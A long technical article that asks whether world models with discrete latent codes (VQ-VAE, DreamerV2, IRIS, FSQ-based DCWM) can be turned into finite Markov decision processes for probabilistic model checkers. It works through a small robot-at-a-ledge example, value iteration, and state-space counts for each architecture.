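# Model-checking world models with discrete latent states: from VQ-VAE codes and categorical latents to finite Markov decision processes

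## Discrete-latent world models and what a model checker needs

A world model is a learned model that predicts what happens next from the current situation and an action. Researchers use world models mostly in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to act from trial and reward. The agent can practise or plan inside the world model, so it needs fewer tries in the real environment. Observations are often camera images or game frames, so most world models first compress each observation into a smaller latent representation and make their predictions there. This representation is a list of real numbers in some models and a code in others, where a code is one discrete value or a tuple of discrete values from a finite set.

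Probabilistic model checking is an older and separate field. A model checker, such as PRISM or Storm, is a program that computes whether a finite model satisfies a formal property, or the probability that it does. One such property is that a robot never drives off a ledge. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, trace the earliest work to the 1980s, when the aim was to prove randomised algorithms correct. Later uses include analysing pacemaker designs, satellite reliability and the failures of an airbag system. Engineers usually write the model themselves, in a modelling language.

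Training produces a world model, so nobody has to write one by hand, and if its latents are discrete, it has finitely many codes. How far a model checker can use these codes as a ready-made state space depends on details of both the world model and the checker, starting with where the codes come from.

### How a network learns a discrete code

Van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, introduced the vector-quantised variational autoencoder, or VQ-VAE. An autoencoder is a pair of networks: an encoder compresses the input, and a decoder tries to rebuild the input from the compressed version. The VQ-VAE puts a codebook between them, a finite list of $K$ vectors $e_1, \dots, e_K$. An observation $x$ then passes through three steps:

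1. The encoder turns $x$ into a vector $z_e(x)$ of the same length as the codebook vectors.
2. A nearest-neighbour lookup finds the closest codebook vector, $k = \arg\min_j \lVert z_e(x) - e_j \rVert$.
3. The decoder receives $e_k$ in place of $z_e(x)$ and reconstructs $x$ from it.

The integer $k$ is the code. For images, the encoder produces a grid of vectors and each grid position gets its own integer, so the code is a tuple of integers. Van den Oord and colleagues compressed 128 × 128 colour images to a 32 × 32 grid with $K = 512$, which takes about 43 times fewer bits. Each grid position is a latent factor, meaning one of the discrete variables that make up a code.

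Step 2 causes a problem for training, which uses gradients to calculate how the error would change under a tiny change to each weight. A tiny change to $z_e(x)$ almost always leaves the nearest codebook vector the same, so the derivative of the lookup is zero and the encoder gets no training signal. The usual solution is the straight-through estimator, which performs the lookup normally on the forward pass but copies the gradient at the decoder's input straight to the encoder's output on the backward pass.

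That trick leaves the codebook vectors themselves without a gradient, which is why the VQ-VAE loss has three parts. Written as a quantity to minimise, it is

$$-\log p(x \mid e_k) \;+\; \lVert \mathrm{sg}[z_e(x)] - e_k \rVert^2 \;+\; \beta\, \lVert z_e(x) - \mathrm{sg}[e_k] \rVert^2 .$$

The symbol sg stands for "stop gradient", an operation that changes nothing on the forward pass and blocks the gradient on the backward pass. The first term is the reconstruction error, which trains the decoder and, through the straight-through copy, the encoder. The second term, the codebook loss, moves the chosen codebook vector towards the encoder's output. The third, the commitment loss, keeps the encoder's output near the chosen vector; without it, the outputs can grow faster than the codebook can follow. Van den Oord and colleagues set $\beta = 0.25$ and saw no real difference in the results for values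 between 0.1 and 2.0. *Generative Models* (2026) describes a common substitute for the second term, a running average that keeps each codebook vector at the mean of the encoder outputs assigned to it.

The VQ-VAE lost little accuracy by using discrete latents. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it needed 4.67 bits per dimension (lower is better), compared with 4.51 for a similar autoencoder with continuous latents and 5.14 for an earlier method of training discrete latents. But a VQ-VAE alone only compresses images and does not model actions or time. A world model also needs a second network that predicts the next code from the current code and the action.

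### Categorical variables, bits and rounded numbers

Several other constructions also yield codes, and they differ in ways that carry over to the finite model.

*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) describes DreamerV2, a game-playing agent whose encoder outputs probabilities for 32 categorical variables with 32 classes each. The program draws one class per variable instead of looking up a code in a codebook. Written as zeros and ones, the result is a vector of length 1,024 with exactly 32 ones. Because the draw is random, the same frame can receive different codes, whereas a trained VQ-VAE encoder always maps a frame to the same code.

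A categorical variable with two classes is a single bit. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, studied network units that output 1 with a probability computed from their input and 0 otherwise. A layer of $n$ such units gives an $n$-bit code, which is convenient for model checking because much model-checking software already works on bits.

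Finite scalar quantization, or FSQ, replaces the learned codebook with rounding. Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues (2023), in *Finite Scalar Quantization*, have the encoder output only a few numbers, typically fewer than ten. A squashing function bounds each number and the program rounds it to an integer. With an odd number of levels $L$ the rule is

$$\hat z_i = \mathrm{round}\big(\lfloor L/2 \rfloor \tanh(z_i)\big).$$

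With $L = 5$ levels, finite scalar quantization (FSQ) maps the encoder output (0.4, −1.5, 0.1) to the code (1, −2, 0). It doubles the hyperbolic tangent of each number, giving about 0.76, −1.81 and 0.20, and rounds the results. In general, $d$ numbers with $L$ levels each give $L^d$ possible codes, so here there are $5^3 = 125$. Mentzer and colleagues illustrate the case of three levels and three dimensions, which has 27. The rounding needs the straight-through estimator, but FSQ needs no codebook or commitment loss because there is no codebook to learn. In an image generator trained on ImageNet, FSQ used 100% of its codes and the VQ version used 81%, at nearly equal image quality. Unused codes are a mild form of codebook collapse.

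Binary quantizers use the same idea with only two levels per number. *Discrete Tokenization for Multimodal LLMs* (2025) compares FSQ with two of them, LFQ and BSQ, and explains that FSQ and LFQ divide the latent space into box-shaped cells, while BSQ spreads its codes evenly over a sphere.

### Passing gradients through a random draw

Sampling a class blocks gradients just as rounding does. Bengio and colleagues compared several remedies. One multiplies the final loss by the difference between the sampled bit and its probability. This estimator is unbiased, meaning correct on average, but it is noisy, and the noise grows with the number of latent variables. The straight-through estimator is biased but far less noisy, and it prevailed in practice. DreamerV2 implements it in one line of code, which sets the sample to `sample + probs - stop_grad(probs)`. The last two terms cancel on the forward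 pass and leave the hard sample, while on the backward pass only the middle term has a gradient.

Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, proposed a more careful stand-in for the draw. They start from a known fact. To sample from a categorical distribution with probabilities $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_k$, one can add independent random noise $g_i$ from the Gumbel distribution to each $\log \pi_i$ and take the largest. Gumbel-softmax replaces "take the largest" with a smooth version:

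$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log \pi_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau\big)} .$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharp $y$ is. Near zero, $y is almost a vector with a single 1, but the gradients are very noisy. Raising $\tau$ reduces the noise but makes $y$ a blend of classes. The straight-through variant uses the hard class on the forward pass and the gradient of $y$ on the backward pass. Jang and colleagues tested the estimators on handwritten-digit autoencoders with 20 ten-class latents. The loss was 110.9 for the plain straight-through estimator, 107.8 for straight-through Gumbel-softmax and 101.5 for the fully smooth version. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) applies the same split between forward and backward passes to simulations of discrete reaction events and finds the gradients effective despite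 their bias.

The forward pass matters for later model checking because it determines which inputs the next-code predictor is trained on. In straight-through training, the predictor receives only hard codes, while in the fully smooth version it trains on blends of codes and receives hard codes only later.

Even a world model trained with straight-through samples can leave the finite set of codes when it is used. Scannell, Nakhaei and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control*, built a world model on FSQ codes and trained it with straight-through Gumbel-softmax samples. When planning, however, their agent computes the probability-weighted average of all codes instead of sampling a next code, and continues from that average, which need not be a code. A finite model over the codes would therefore describe the distribution the network learned but not the trajectories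 the planner compares.

### Why practitioners adopted discrete codes

Discrete codes became popular because agents scored better with them, not because of verification. When Hafner and colleagues swapped Gaussian latents for categorical ones, scores rose on 42 of 55 Atari games, fell on 8 and stayed within 5% on the other 5. They wrote that they did not know why, but offered hypotheses. One that bears on safety is that a categorical prediction can assign half its probability to each of two very different outcomes, while a single Gaussian has to cover both with one peak.

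Meyer, White and Machado (2023), in *Harnessing Discrete Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, studied the world model separately from the agent in three small grid worlds: an empty room, a room with a wall to cross, and a room with a locked door and a key. In the two harder rooms, the environment replaced 10% of actions with a different, random one. They trained an encoder on a million random-walk transitions, froze it, and then trained a transition network on its output. To score the learned model, they ran a fixed policy for 30 steps in it and in the real environment, 10,000 times each, and measured the distance between the two state distributions.

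In the empty room, all the representations Meyer and colleagues tried did equally well. In the other two environments, VQ-VAE codes gave clearly more accurate models than continuous latents did. The continuous models rarely predicted the agent getting through the gap in the wall and were poor at predicting when it would pick up the key or pass the door, all of which are rare in random-walk data. The advantage of discrete codes shrank as the transition network grew, and past a certain size the methods were indistinguishable, so discrete codes helped only when the network was too small for its environment.

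Discreteness alone doesn't explain the gain in accuracy either. Meyer and colleagues gave the transition network the output of one VQ-VAE in two forms, as codebook vectors and as one-hot vectors (all zeros except for a single 1 that marks the chosen entry). The two forms carry the same information and take finitely many values, yet the one-hot form was far more accurate. They attribute this to its sparse, binary format. Scannell and colleagues got nearly the opposite result on simulated robots. Discrete latents again beat continuous ones, but the agent failed to learn at all when the transition network received one-hot vectors instead of FSQ codes. They attribute this to the order in joint angles and speeds, which FSQ codes keep and one-hot vectors discard. This could plausibly reconcile the two findings, since a grid world has little such order to lose, but neither group tested it on the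 other's tasks.

Meyer and colleagues' comparison of state distributions is the evidence closest to what a model checker relies on, but it covers only one policy per environment. A checker's answer may depend on how the model behaves under every policy, including ones that nobody ran.

### What a model checker takes as input

The standard input is a Markov decision process, or MDP: a model in which an agent picks an action in each state and chance decides where that action leads. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, define it as a tuple $(S, s_0, Act, P, AP, L)$ with these parts:

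- $S$, a finite set of states, and $s_0$, the initial state
- $Act$, a finite set of actions, some of which may be unavailable in some states
- $P$, which gives for each state and available action a probability for every next state
- $AP$ and $L$, a finite list of propositions such as "crash", and a labelling that declares which of them are true in each state.

A property can refer to states only through their labels.

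A user can supply the whole table or write a program that generates it. In the tutorial's Python library, the user provides an initial state and functions for the available actions, the next-state probabilities and the labels. The library starts at $s_0$, tries every action in each state it finds, and adds any new next states until there are none left to add. The running example is a children's board game about harvesting fruit before a raven arrives. A small version has 90 states, and the full game has about 22,500. The user must ensure that the number of states is finite so that the exploration ends. The user must also ensure that the equality test for states covers everything that distinguishes them, or the library will merge states that have different futures.

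A much smaller example is enough for the rest of the argument. A robot has to pass a ledge. Its MDP has four states, and the initial state is "clear".

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| clear | go | goal 0.9, near edge 0.1 |
| near edge | go | crash 0.5, goal 0.5 |
| near edge | back | clear 1 |
| goal | stay | goal 1 |
| crash | stay | crash 1 |

The label "crash" is true only in the crash state, and "goal" only in the goal state.

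### Properties and policies

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) is a common language for properties of such models. Its formulas combine labels with "and" and "not", the temporal operators "next" (X) and "until" (U), and a probability bound. "Eventually crash", written F crash, is shorthand for "true until crash". Properties about whether a model ever reaches some set of states are called reachability properties, and many safety requirements can be expressed this way. *Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also includes an "until" with a time limit, which can express "crash within two steps".

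The probability of a crash in an MDP depends on the agent's policy, the rule that picks an action given the history so far. Each policy gives a definite probability, so model checkers report the highest and lowest over all policies. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) explains the notation, in which $P_{\max=?}[\mathrm{F}\ crash]$ stands for the highest crash probability and $P_{\min=?}[\mathrm{F}\ crash]$ for the lowest. The maximum is the figure to use when one does not trust the controller or does not know it yet. The minimum shows how safe a controller could be.

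For the robot, both follow from a few lines of algebra. Let $x_c$ and $x_n$ be the maximum crash probabilities from "clear" and "near edge". From the crash state the probability is 1 and from the goal it is 0. Hence

$$x_c = 0.9 \cdot 0 + 0.1\, x_n, \qquad x_n = \max(0.5 \cdot 1 + 0.5 \cdot 0,\; x_c).$$

Since $x_n$ is at most 1, $x_c$ is at most 0.1. Going on is worth 0.5, which is larger, so $x_n = 0.5$ and $x_c = 0.05$. The worst policy takes the gamble whenever it gets near the edge.

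The minimum satisfies the same equations with min in place of max and unknowns $y_c$ and $y_n$. "Back" is now the better option, so $y_n = y_c = 0.1\, y_n$, which forces both to be 0. A robot that always backs away never takes the one transition that leads to a crash. It also reaches the goal with probability 1, because the chance of landing near the edge $n$ times in a row is $0.1^n$.

The requirement "under every policy, the crash probability is at most 0.05" thus holds from "clear", where the maximum is exactly 0.05, but a limit of 0.01 would fail. A policy with memory cannot raise the crash probability above 0.05. For example, backing away once and gambling the next time only adds another 0.9 chance of reaching the goal first. More generally, *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) restates the standard theorem that, for reachability in a finite MDP,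 some optimal policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state.

### Value iteration

Larger models need an algorithm. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) lists linear programming, policy iteration and value iteration, and names value iteration as the most common in checking tools. It applies the equations above over and over. Begin with 1 for the target states and 0 for all others. In each round, give every non-target state the value of its best action under the previous round's numbers:

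$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s, a, s')\, V_k(s').$$

Here are the first rounds for two queries, the robot's maximum probability of crashing and its maximum probability of reaching the goal.

| Round | Crash, from clear | Crash, from near edge | Goal, from clear | Goal, from near edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
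| 4 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.995 | 0.99 |

The values after round $k$ are also the probabilities of crashing or reaching the goal within $k$ steps. From "clear", the robot cannot crash within one step, and its maximum probability of crashing within two steps is 0.05. The crash columns stop changing after two rounds. The goal columns approach 1 but never reach it, because under the best policy the robot can loop between "clear" and "near edge" any number of times.

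Stopping value iteration when its estimates barely change is unsafe. Suppose that from some state, a system crashes with probability one in a million per step and otherwise stays in that state. The true probability of an eventual crash is 1, but value iteration raises its estimate by only about a millionth per round, so a program that stops when changes fall below 0.00001 would report a probability of almost zero. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) gives a variant that avoids this kind of error. *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the general remedy, which is to compute a lower and an upper bound together. It also notes that value iteration can take exponentially many rounds in the worst case, while linear programming stays polynomial, but that value iteration is often faster on common benchmarks.

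### The question in exact form

A trained world model with discrete latents has an encoder and a network that outputs probabilities for the next code. On paper, this closely resembles the tutorial's recipe, with the encoder's output for a first observation as $s_0$ and the network as the next-state function. But the code can allow far more states than the environment has. In the wall-crossing room of Meyer and colleagues, a 90-bit code allows about $10^{27}$ combinations, but the room has only 172 distinct states. Kwiatkowska and colleagues cite an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol with more than $10^{10}$ states as a success for compact encodings such as decision diagrams. Some world models, including DreamerV2, also carry a continuous memory from step to step, so two moments with the same code can have different probabilities for the next one.

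Atari games and grid worlds have finitely many actions, but the robot tasks of Scannell and colleagues have continuous ones, with one simulated dog taking 38 numbers per step. *Efficient Planning in a Compact Latent Action Space* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows one way to make such actions finite, by training a VQ-VAE on recorded trajectories and letting each of 512 codes stand for three steps of movement. A maximum over those codes would leave out any action missing from the recordings, possibly including the worst one. The training of these models also doesn't mark any code as a crash.

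The following sections cover which of these components a trained discrete-latent world model already supplies and which someone must still construct: the finite state set $S$, the initial state $s_0$, the finite action set $Act$, the transition probabilities $P$, and the labels $AP$ and $L$.

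## Finding the full state and counting its values

The codes of a discrete-latent world model can serve as the state set $S$ of a finite MDP only if the current code and the action together determine the probabilities of the next code. In many published models they don't, because the network also uses a memory of earlier steps. The model checker therefore needs the full state, meaning everything the world model needs to predict the next step.

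### A test for the full state

Somewhere in the program of every world model there is a function that takes one imagined step. To find the full state:

1. List every input of that function.
2. Cross off the action, the trained weights and any fresh random numbers. The agent chooses the action, the weights stay fixed after training, and the transition probabilities already account for the random numbers.
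3. Check that the function, or the code around it, produces a new value for everything that remains, so that the next step can run.

The remaining items make up the full state $s_t$. The model can then draw $s_{t+1}$ from $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ without using anything else from the past, which is the Markov property an MDP requires.

Leaving an item out of the state can make the computed crash probability too low, as the robot at the ledge shows. Suppose that the code records only the robot's position, while a separate memory holds its speed. Going on from "near edge" leads to a crash with probability 0.9 if the robot arrived fast and 0.1 if it arrived slowly, and the two cases are equally common in the data. A table over codes alone contains the average, 0.5, which gives a maximum crash probability of $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$ from "clear". But if the robot always arrives fast under some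 policy, the maximum in the world model is $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. The table would then satisfy a limit of 0.05 that the world model violates. This error comes from the choice of states and can occur even if the world model is perfectly accurate.

### Dreamer: a code and a recurrent state

The world model of DreamerV2 is a recurrent state-space model. Hafner and colleagues define its core by three equations:

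$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t), \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the image, $z_t$ is the code, and $h_t$ is the recurrent state, a vector of real numbers that a gated recurrent unit (GRU) updates at every step. The encoder $q$ draws the code when an image is available. During imagination no image is available, so the predictor $p$ draws the code from $h_t$ alone.

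One imagined step thus takes $h$, $z$ and the action as inputs, so the state is the pair $(h, z)$. Hafner and colleagues also treat this pair as the model state, and note that the sequence of such states is Markovian. The code $z$ alone is an incomplete state, like a robot's position without its speed.

The encoder equation also contains $h_t$, so the code for an image depends on what came before it, and the same image can get different codes after different histories. A single image is therefore not enough to determine the checker's initial state $s_0$. The checker also needs a starting value for $h$, which the user can either compute by running the model over the preceding frames or choose directly.

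DreamerV2 has 32 latent factors with 32 classes each, which gives

$$32^{32} = (2^5)^{32} = 2^{160} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{48}$$

codes. Its recurrent state has 600 real numbers, so the full state space consists of $10^{48}$ copies of a 600-dimensional continuous space, and is infinite.

DreamerV3 keeps this structure at a larger scale. The default version in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) has 200 million parameters, with 8,192 recurrent units and 64 classes per latent factor. If there are 32 factors, as in DreamerV2, the number of codes is $64^{32} = 2^{192}$, or about $6 \times 10^{57}$. The number of classes per factor grows with network size, from 16 in the smallest version to 96 in the largest, so the number of codes depends on the version.

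Even these models have finitely many reachable states over a bounded number of steps. From a single starting pair $(h_0, z_0)$, the later recurrent states depend only on the codes and actions, so with finitely many actions, only finitely many states are reachable within $T$ steps. But DreamerV2 trains its agent on rollouts of 15 steps, and there are $(2^{160})^{15} = 2^{2400}$ code sequences of that length, before counting actions. Model checking takes less work when different paths reach the same state, but these paths have no particular reason to do so, because two different histories will generally leave slightly different numbers in $h$.

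### A VQ-VAE with a recurrent network

*Smaller World Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Robine, Uelwer and Harmeling, 2020) describes an Atari world model built around a VQ-VAE. The encoder maps a stack of the last four frames to a 6 × 6 grid of indices into a codebook of 128 vectors. There are $128^{36} = 2^{252} \approx 7 \times 10^{75}$ possible grids.

Their derivation passes through a version that would suit a model checker. It predicts the next code from the current code and the action,

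$$z_{t+1} \sim p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t),$$

so the code is the full state and the MDP is finite. They then add a recurrent variable, on the grounds that it can improve the predictions:

$$h_t \sim p(h_t \mid z_t, a_t, h_{t-1}), \qquad z_{t+1} \sim p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t, h_t).$$

The trained network uses this second version, with a two-cell convolutional LSTM, a recurrent network whose memory is a grid of real numbers. The full state is $(z_t, h_{t-1})$, which again has infinitely many possible values.

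### Transformers: a window of past tokens

IRIS, which Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret (2022), in *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models*, introduced, has no recurrent vector in its world model. A discrete autoencoder turns each frame into $K$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $N$, and a transformer, a network that reads a sequence and predicts what follows, generates the next frame token by token:

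$$\hat z_{t+1}^k \sim p(\hat z_{t+1}^k \mid z_{\le t},\, a_{\le t},\, \hat z_{t+1}^{<k}).$$

The tokens $\hat z_{t+1}^{<k}$ are those already drawn for the same frame. They are intermediate results within one step, so the state between steps doesn't need to include them, but it must include the earlier frames and actions. The transformer can recompute anything it derives from these, so it is enough to store the frames' tokens and the actions, all of which are discrete.

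The full state is therefore the content of the context window, the stretch of history that the transformer takes as input. This is the standard way to handle a process whose next step depends on several earlier ones. If tomorrow's weather depends on today's and yesterday's, the weather on both days can serve as the state. The process is then Markovian, but the state set is larger.

For Atari, Micheli and colleagues set $K = 16$, $N = 512$ and the window to 20 time steps. The arithmetic is

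$$512^{16} = (2^9)^{16} = 2^{144} \approx 2 \times 10^{43} \text{ codes per frame}, \qquad (2^{144})^{20} = 2^{2880} \approx 10^{867} \text{ per window.}$$

A full window also holds the 19 actions between its frames. An Atari joystick offers at most 18 choices for each action, so the actions multiply the count by only about $10^{24}$ at most. Shorter windows at the start of an episode add almost nothing to the total.

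IRIS trains its agent on 20-step rollouts that start from a single real frame and just fit into the window. A property such as "eventually crash" can take any number of steps to come true, so whoever builds the finite MDP must decide what happens once the window is full. Dropping the oldest frame is one option, and a different rule gives a different MDP.

*Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2024) describes $\Delta$-IRIS, a later model from the same group that needs only four tokens per frame in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game. Each token has 1,024 possible values, so there are $2^{40}$ possible codes, about a trillion, compared with $2^{160}$ for an IRIS with 16 tokens from the same vocabulary. It needs fewer tokens because they encode only the changes since the last frame that could not be predicted from the action. When Micheli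 and colleagues replaced the predicted tokens with random ones, the agent in the imagined game could still cut down a tree and build a crafting table, but cows appeared and vanished incoherently.

A $\Delta$-IRIS code might stand for "a cow appeared on the left", but it doesn't determine where the agent is or what it carries. The decoder needs the past frames and actions to turn the code into an image. The transformer also reads continuous summaries of past frames, which Micheli and colleagues call I-tokens. Without the I-tokens, the average return after 10 million frames fell from 16.1 to 12.6. The code is small because most of the state is in a continuous part, whose values a checker cannot list.

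*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, lists TransDreamer and STORM as variants of Dreamer that replace the recurrent network with a transformer, and S4WM as one that uses a structured state-space model. The window argument for IRIS also applies to a transformer that reads only discrete codes and actions. With codes the size of DreamerV2's and a window of 20 steps, there would be $2^{3200}$ combinations of codes. A structured state-space model run step by step carries a continuous vector, as Dreamer's recurrent network does.

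### What the policy adds

These states are enough to compute a maximum or minimum over all policies. Computing the crash probability of one trained agent also requires adding that agent's memory to the state. The agent in IRIS receives reconstructed images and has its own LSTM with 512 real numbers, so checking it would bring back the continuous memory that the world model avoids. DreamerV2's agent takes only $(h, z)$ as input, and Robine and colleagues' agent takes only the code, so neither adds anything to the state.

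### A model whose code is the full state

The Discrete Codebook World Model (DCWM) of Scannell and colleagues passes the test with its code alone. Its dynamics network takes a code $c$ and an action and returns probabilities for the next code:

$$c_{t+1} \sim \mathrm{Categorical}(p_1, \dots, p_{|\mathcal C|}), \qquad p_i = p(c_{t+1} = c^{(i)} \mid c_t, a_t).$$

The state includes no recurrent vector or window. The latent has 512 dimensions, each with $5 \times 3 = 15$ possible values, so there are $15^{512} \approx 10^{602}$ codes. This architecture is the closest in form to a finite MDP, but it has about $10^{554}$ times as many codes as DreamerV2.

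DCWM's continuous actions are another obstacle. Its state set $S$ is finite, but its actions must be discretized to get a finite $Act$. Allowing only two settings for each of the 38 numbers in the simulated dog's action would already give $2^{38}$ actions, about 275 billion.

The planner adds another problem because it continues from averaged codes instead of sampled ones. Scannell and colleagues chose this to keep unwanted randomness out of planning. They suggest that it works because the codes are ordered, so an average interpolates between neighbours. For a checker, however, averaging turns the state into a point in a continuous space. The average may even land on a valid code with the wrong meaning. Suppose one dimension encodes the side on which a robot passes a pillar, with values −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. If the model gives half the probability to −1 and half to 1, the average is 0,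 which would mean driving into the pillar. A checker working on sampled codes would consider only −1 and 1, which are both safe.

Only the sampled version has a finite state set. The planner also starts each search from its previous plan, shifted by one step, so checking the complete agent would require adding that plan to the state.

### What a checker can hold

*A Storm is Coming* (2017) describes explicit-state engines, which list every state of a model. Storm's sparse engine and PRISM's explicit engine both build the model directly as a sparse matrix, which stores only transitions with non-zero probability, and calculate on that matrix.

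If each stored transition needs eight bytes for its probability and eight for the number of the next state, a machine with 64 gigabytes of memory has room for four billion transitions, or 400 million states with ten transitions each. The board game in the Storm tutorial fits easily, with about 22,500 states. DreamerV2 has nearly $10^{40}$ times as many codes as the 400 million states that would fit. Even with only one transition per code, a table for the $2^{40}$ codes of $\Delta$-IRIS would take almost 18 terabytes.

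Symbolic engines, which represent sets of states by decision diagrams, can handle larger state spaces, as in the Bluetooth analysis, but they depend on regularity in the model. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) compares Storm's three main engines on 96 benchmark instances. The sparse engine solved 73, more than either engine based on decision diagrams. The paper cautions that the choice of benchmarks matters, because the symbolic engines rely so strongly on the model's structure. A neural network's transitions have no obvious structure of this kind.

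### Nominal, reachable and used states

All the counts so far are nominal, meaning they include every combination of code values. A checker that explores from $s_0$ visits only the reachable states, those the model can get to from $s_0$. Used states are those the encoder assigns to real observations. The nominal, reachable and used counts can differ greatly.

The 8-puzzle is a good example because its number of reachable states is known. Eight numbered tiles and a gap can fill a 3 × 3 board in $9! = 362{,}880$ ways, and sliding moves can reach exactly half of these, or 181,440, from any given start. Eighteen bits are enough to number the reachable boards. A 64-bit latent has $2^{64} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{19}$ nominal values, about 100 trillion for each reachable board.

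For most of the models above, exploration from the start reaches every nominal code in one step, including codes that match no possible board, rather than only the 181,440 meaningful ones. This happens because their predictors produce probabilities through a softmax, a function whose outputs are always positive. In exact arithmetic, every code therefore has some probability of coming next, and DreamerV3's unimix guarantees a minimum probability. A model that predicts exactly one next code per action would not have this problem, since each state would have at most as many successors as there are actions.

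The amount of data limits how many states are used. In a full Atari run, DreamerV2 receives 50 million images and generates 468 billion imagined model states. Even if every imagined state had a different code, they would cover only about $3 \times 10^{-37}$ of the nominal codes. IRIS learns each game from 100,000 interactions, so a trained encoder can map its data to at most about 100,000 of the $2 \times 10^{43}$ possible codes for a frame.

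To count the used codes, one runs the trained encoder over recorded observations and plots the number of distinct codes against the number of observations. If the curve flattens, the recordings probably contain most of the codes that similar data will produce. If it keeps climbing, a table built from the recordings will lack many of the states the agent meets later. Encoders that sample codes at random, like DreamerV2's, first need a fixed rule for choosing a code, such as always taking the most probable class. When the full state includes a recurrent vector, counting codes isn't enough, because the vector may be different at almost every time step.

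An encoder can use the right number of codes without assigning them correctly. *Discrete World Models via Regularization* (2026) tests bit-vector world models on an 8-puzzle whose tiles are handwritten digits, with new handwriting at every time step. An encoder that reacts to the handwriting would use many codes for the same board, and one that confuses two digits would give different boards the same code. An encoder that makes both errors could still use about 181,440 codes, the number of reachable boards.

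### Is floating-point memory finite anyway?

Computers store numbers with finite precision. DreamerV2's recurrent state consists of 600 floating-point numbers of 32 bits each, so it has at most $2^{19{,}200}$ values. Strictly speaking, the program is therefore a finite MDP, and the theorems about finite MDPs apply to it.

This is correct but helps very little. Multiplying by the number of codes gives a count of about $10^{5828}$. If a GRU starts from zero, its numbers stay between −1 and 1, but this reduces the count by only about one bit per number. The recurrent state of the default DreamerV3 has 8,192 units and can alone take up to $10^{78{,}913}$ values.

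Besides size, another problem is that two histories count as different states if they lead to values that differ only in the last binary digit of one unit, even when the model's predictions are practically the same. The reachable part therefore still looks like the tree described earlier. The last digits also depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers, so moving the same weights to another graphics card could give a slightly different MDP.

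A stronger version of the objection is that perhaps most of the recurrent state doesn't matter, and its useful content would fit into a few bits. That may well be true in a simple environment. One could test this by collecting time steps with the same code but different recurrent states and comparing the predicted next-code distributions. If the distributions are nearly the same, the recurrent state contributes little to the next step, although it might still matter several steps later. But to use this finding, someone has to construct the smaller state and show that it preserves the predictions, which amounts to repairing the model.

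### Three repairs and their costs

The simplest fix is to drop the memory and train the transition network on only the current code and action, as Robine and colleagues did in their first version. Mitrea (2024) did this with a Dreamer-like model in a TU Delft bachelor's thesis, *Understanding the Effects of Discrete Representations in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The model needed no memory because the environment was a simplified, deterministic version of Breakout in which the agent observes the full state.

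Mitrea compared discrete and continuous latents in this model, using a tree search to choose the moves. Averaged over three training runs, the discrete version scored about 4 and the continuous one about 6.5. Neither version has a memory, so the gap reflects the effect of discrete codes in this set-up, not the effect of dropping the memory. Hafner and colleagues found the opposite on most Atari games. Mitrea hypothesizes that sampling adds needless randomness in a deterministic game. The thesis covers a single game with limited tuning, which is too little evidence to settle the matter.

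When one observation doesn't show the full state, a model without memory has to average over the states it can't distinguish. The robot's 0.5 is then part of the world model itself, and no choice of states will recover the 0.9 and the 0.1. Stacking frames, as Robine and colleagues do, adds short-term information such as speed to the code, but no information about an enemy that left the screen a minute ago.

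A quantizer could make the recurrent state discrete by rounding it at every step, during training as well as in use. Rounding only after training is riskier, because recurrent states that round to the same value still have different futures, and no single probability is then correct for all of them. The number of values also stays high unless the memory is much smaller. With just one bit for each of DreamerV2's 600 units, code and memory together have $2^{760} \approx 6 \times 10^{228}$ values. A ten-bit memory would multiply the number of codes by only 1,024, if the model could work with so little memory. The equivalent for a transformer is a shorter window. Two frames of IRIS tokens have $2^{288}$ values, which is far below $2^{2880}$ but still far too many for an explicit table.

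**Shrinking the latent.** Even in a model without a memory, the number of codes has to be reduced. Mitrea tried 8, 16, 24, 32 and 40 for both the number of categorical variables and the number of classes in each. The smallest latent has $8^8 = 2^{24}$ codes, about 17 million, which an explicit checker can handle if each state has few transitions. The largest has $40^{40} \approx 10^{64}$ codes.

The number of variables affected the score much more than the number of classes. Extra classes helped somewhat when there were few variables, and beyond a certain total size there was no further gain. This is unwelcome for model checking, because $n$ variables with $m$ classes have $m^n$ codes, and $n$ is in the exponent. Take two latents that both fill 320 places when written as zeros and ones:

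| Variables | Classes each | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40 | $40^8 \approx 7 \times 10^{12}$ |
| 40 | 8 | $8^{40} \approx 10^{36}$ |

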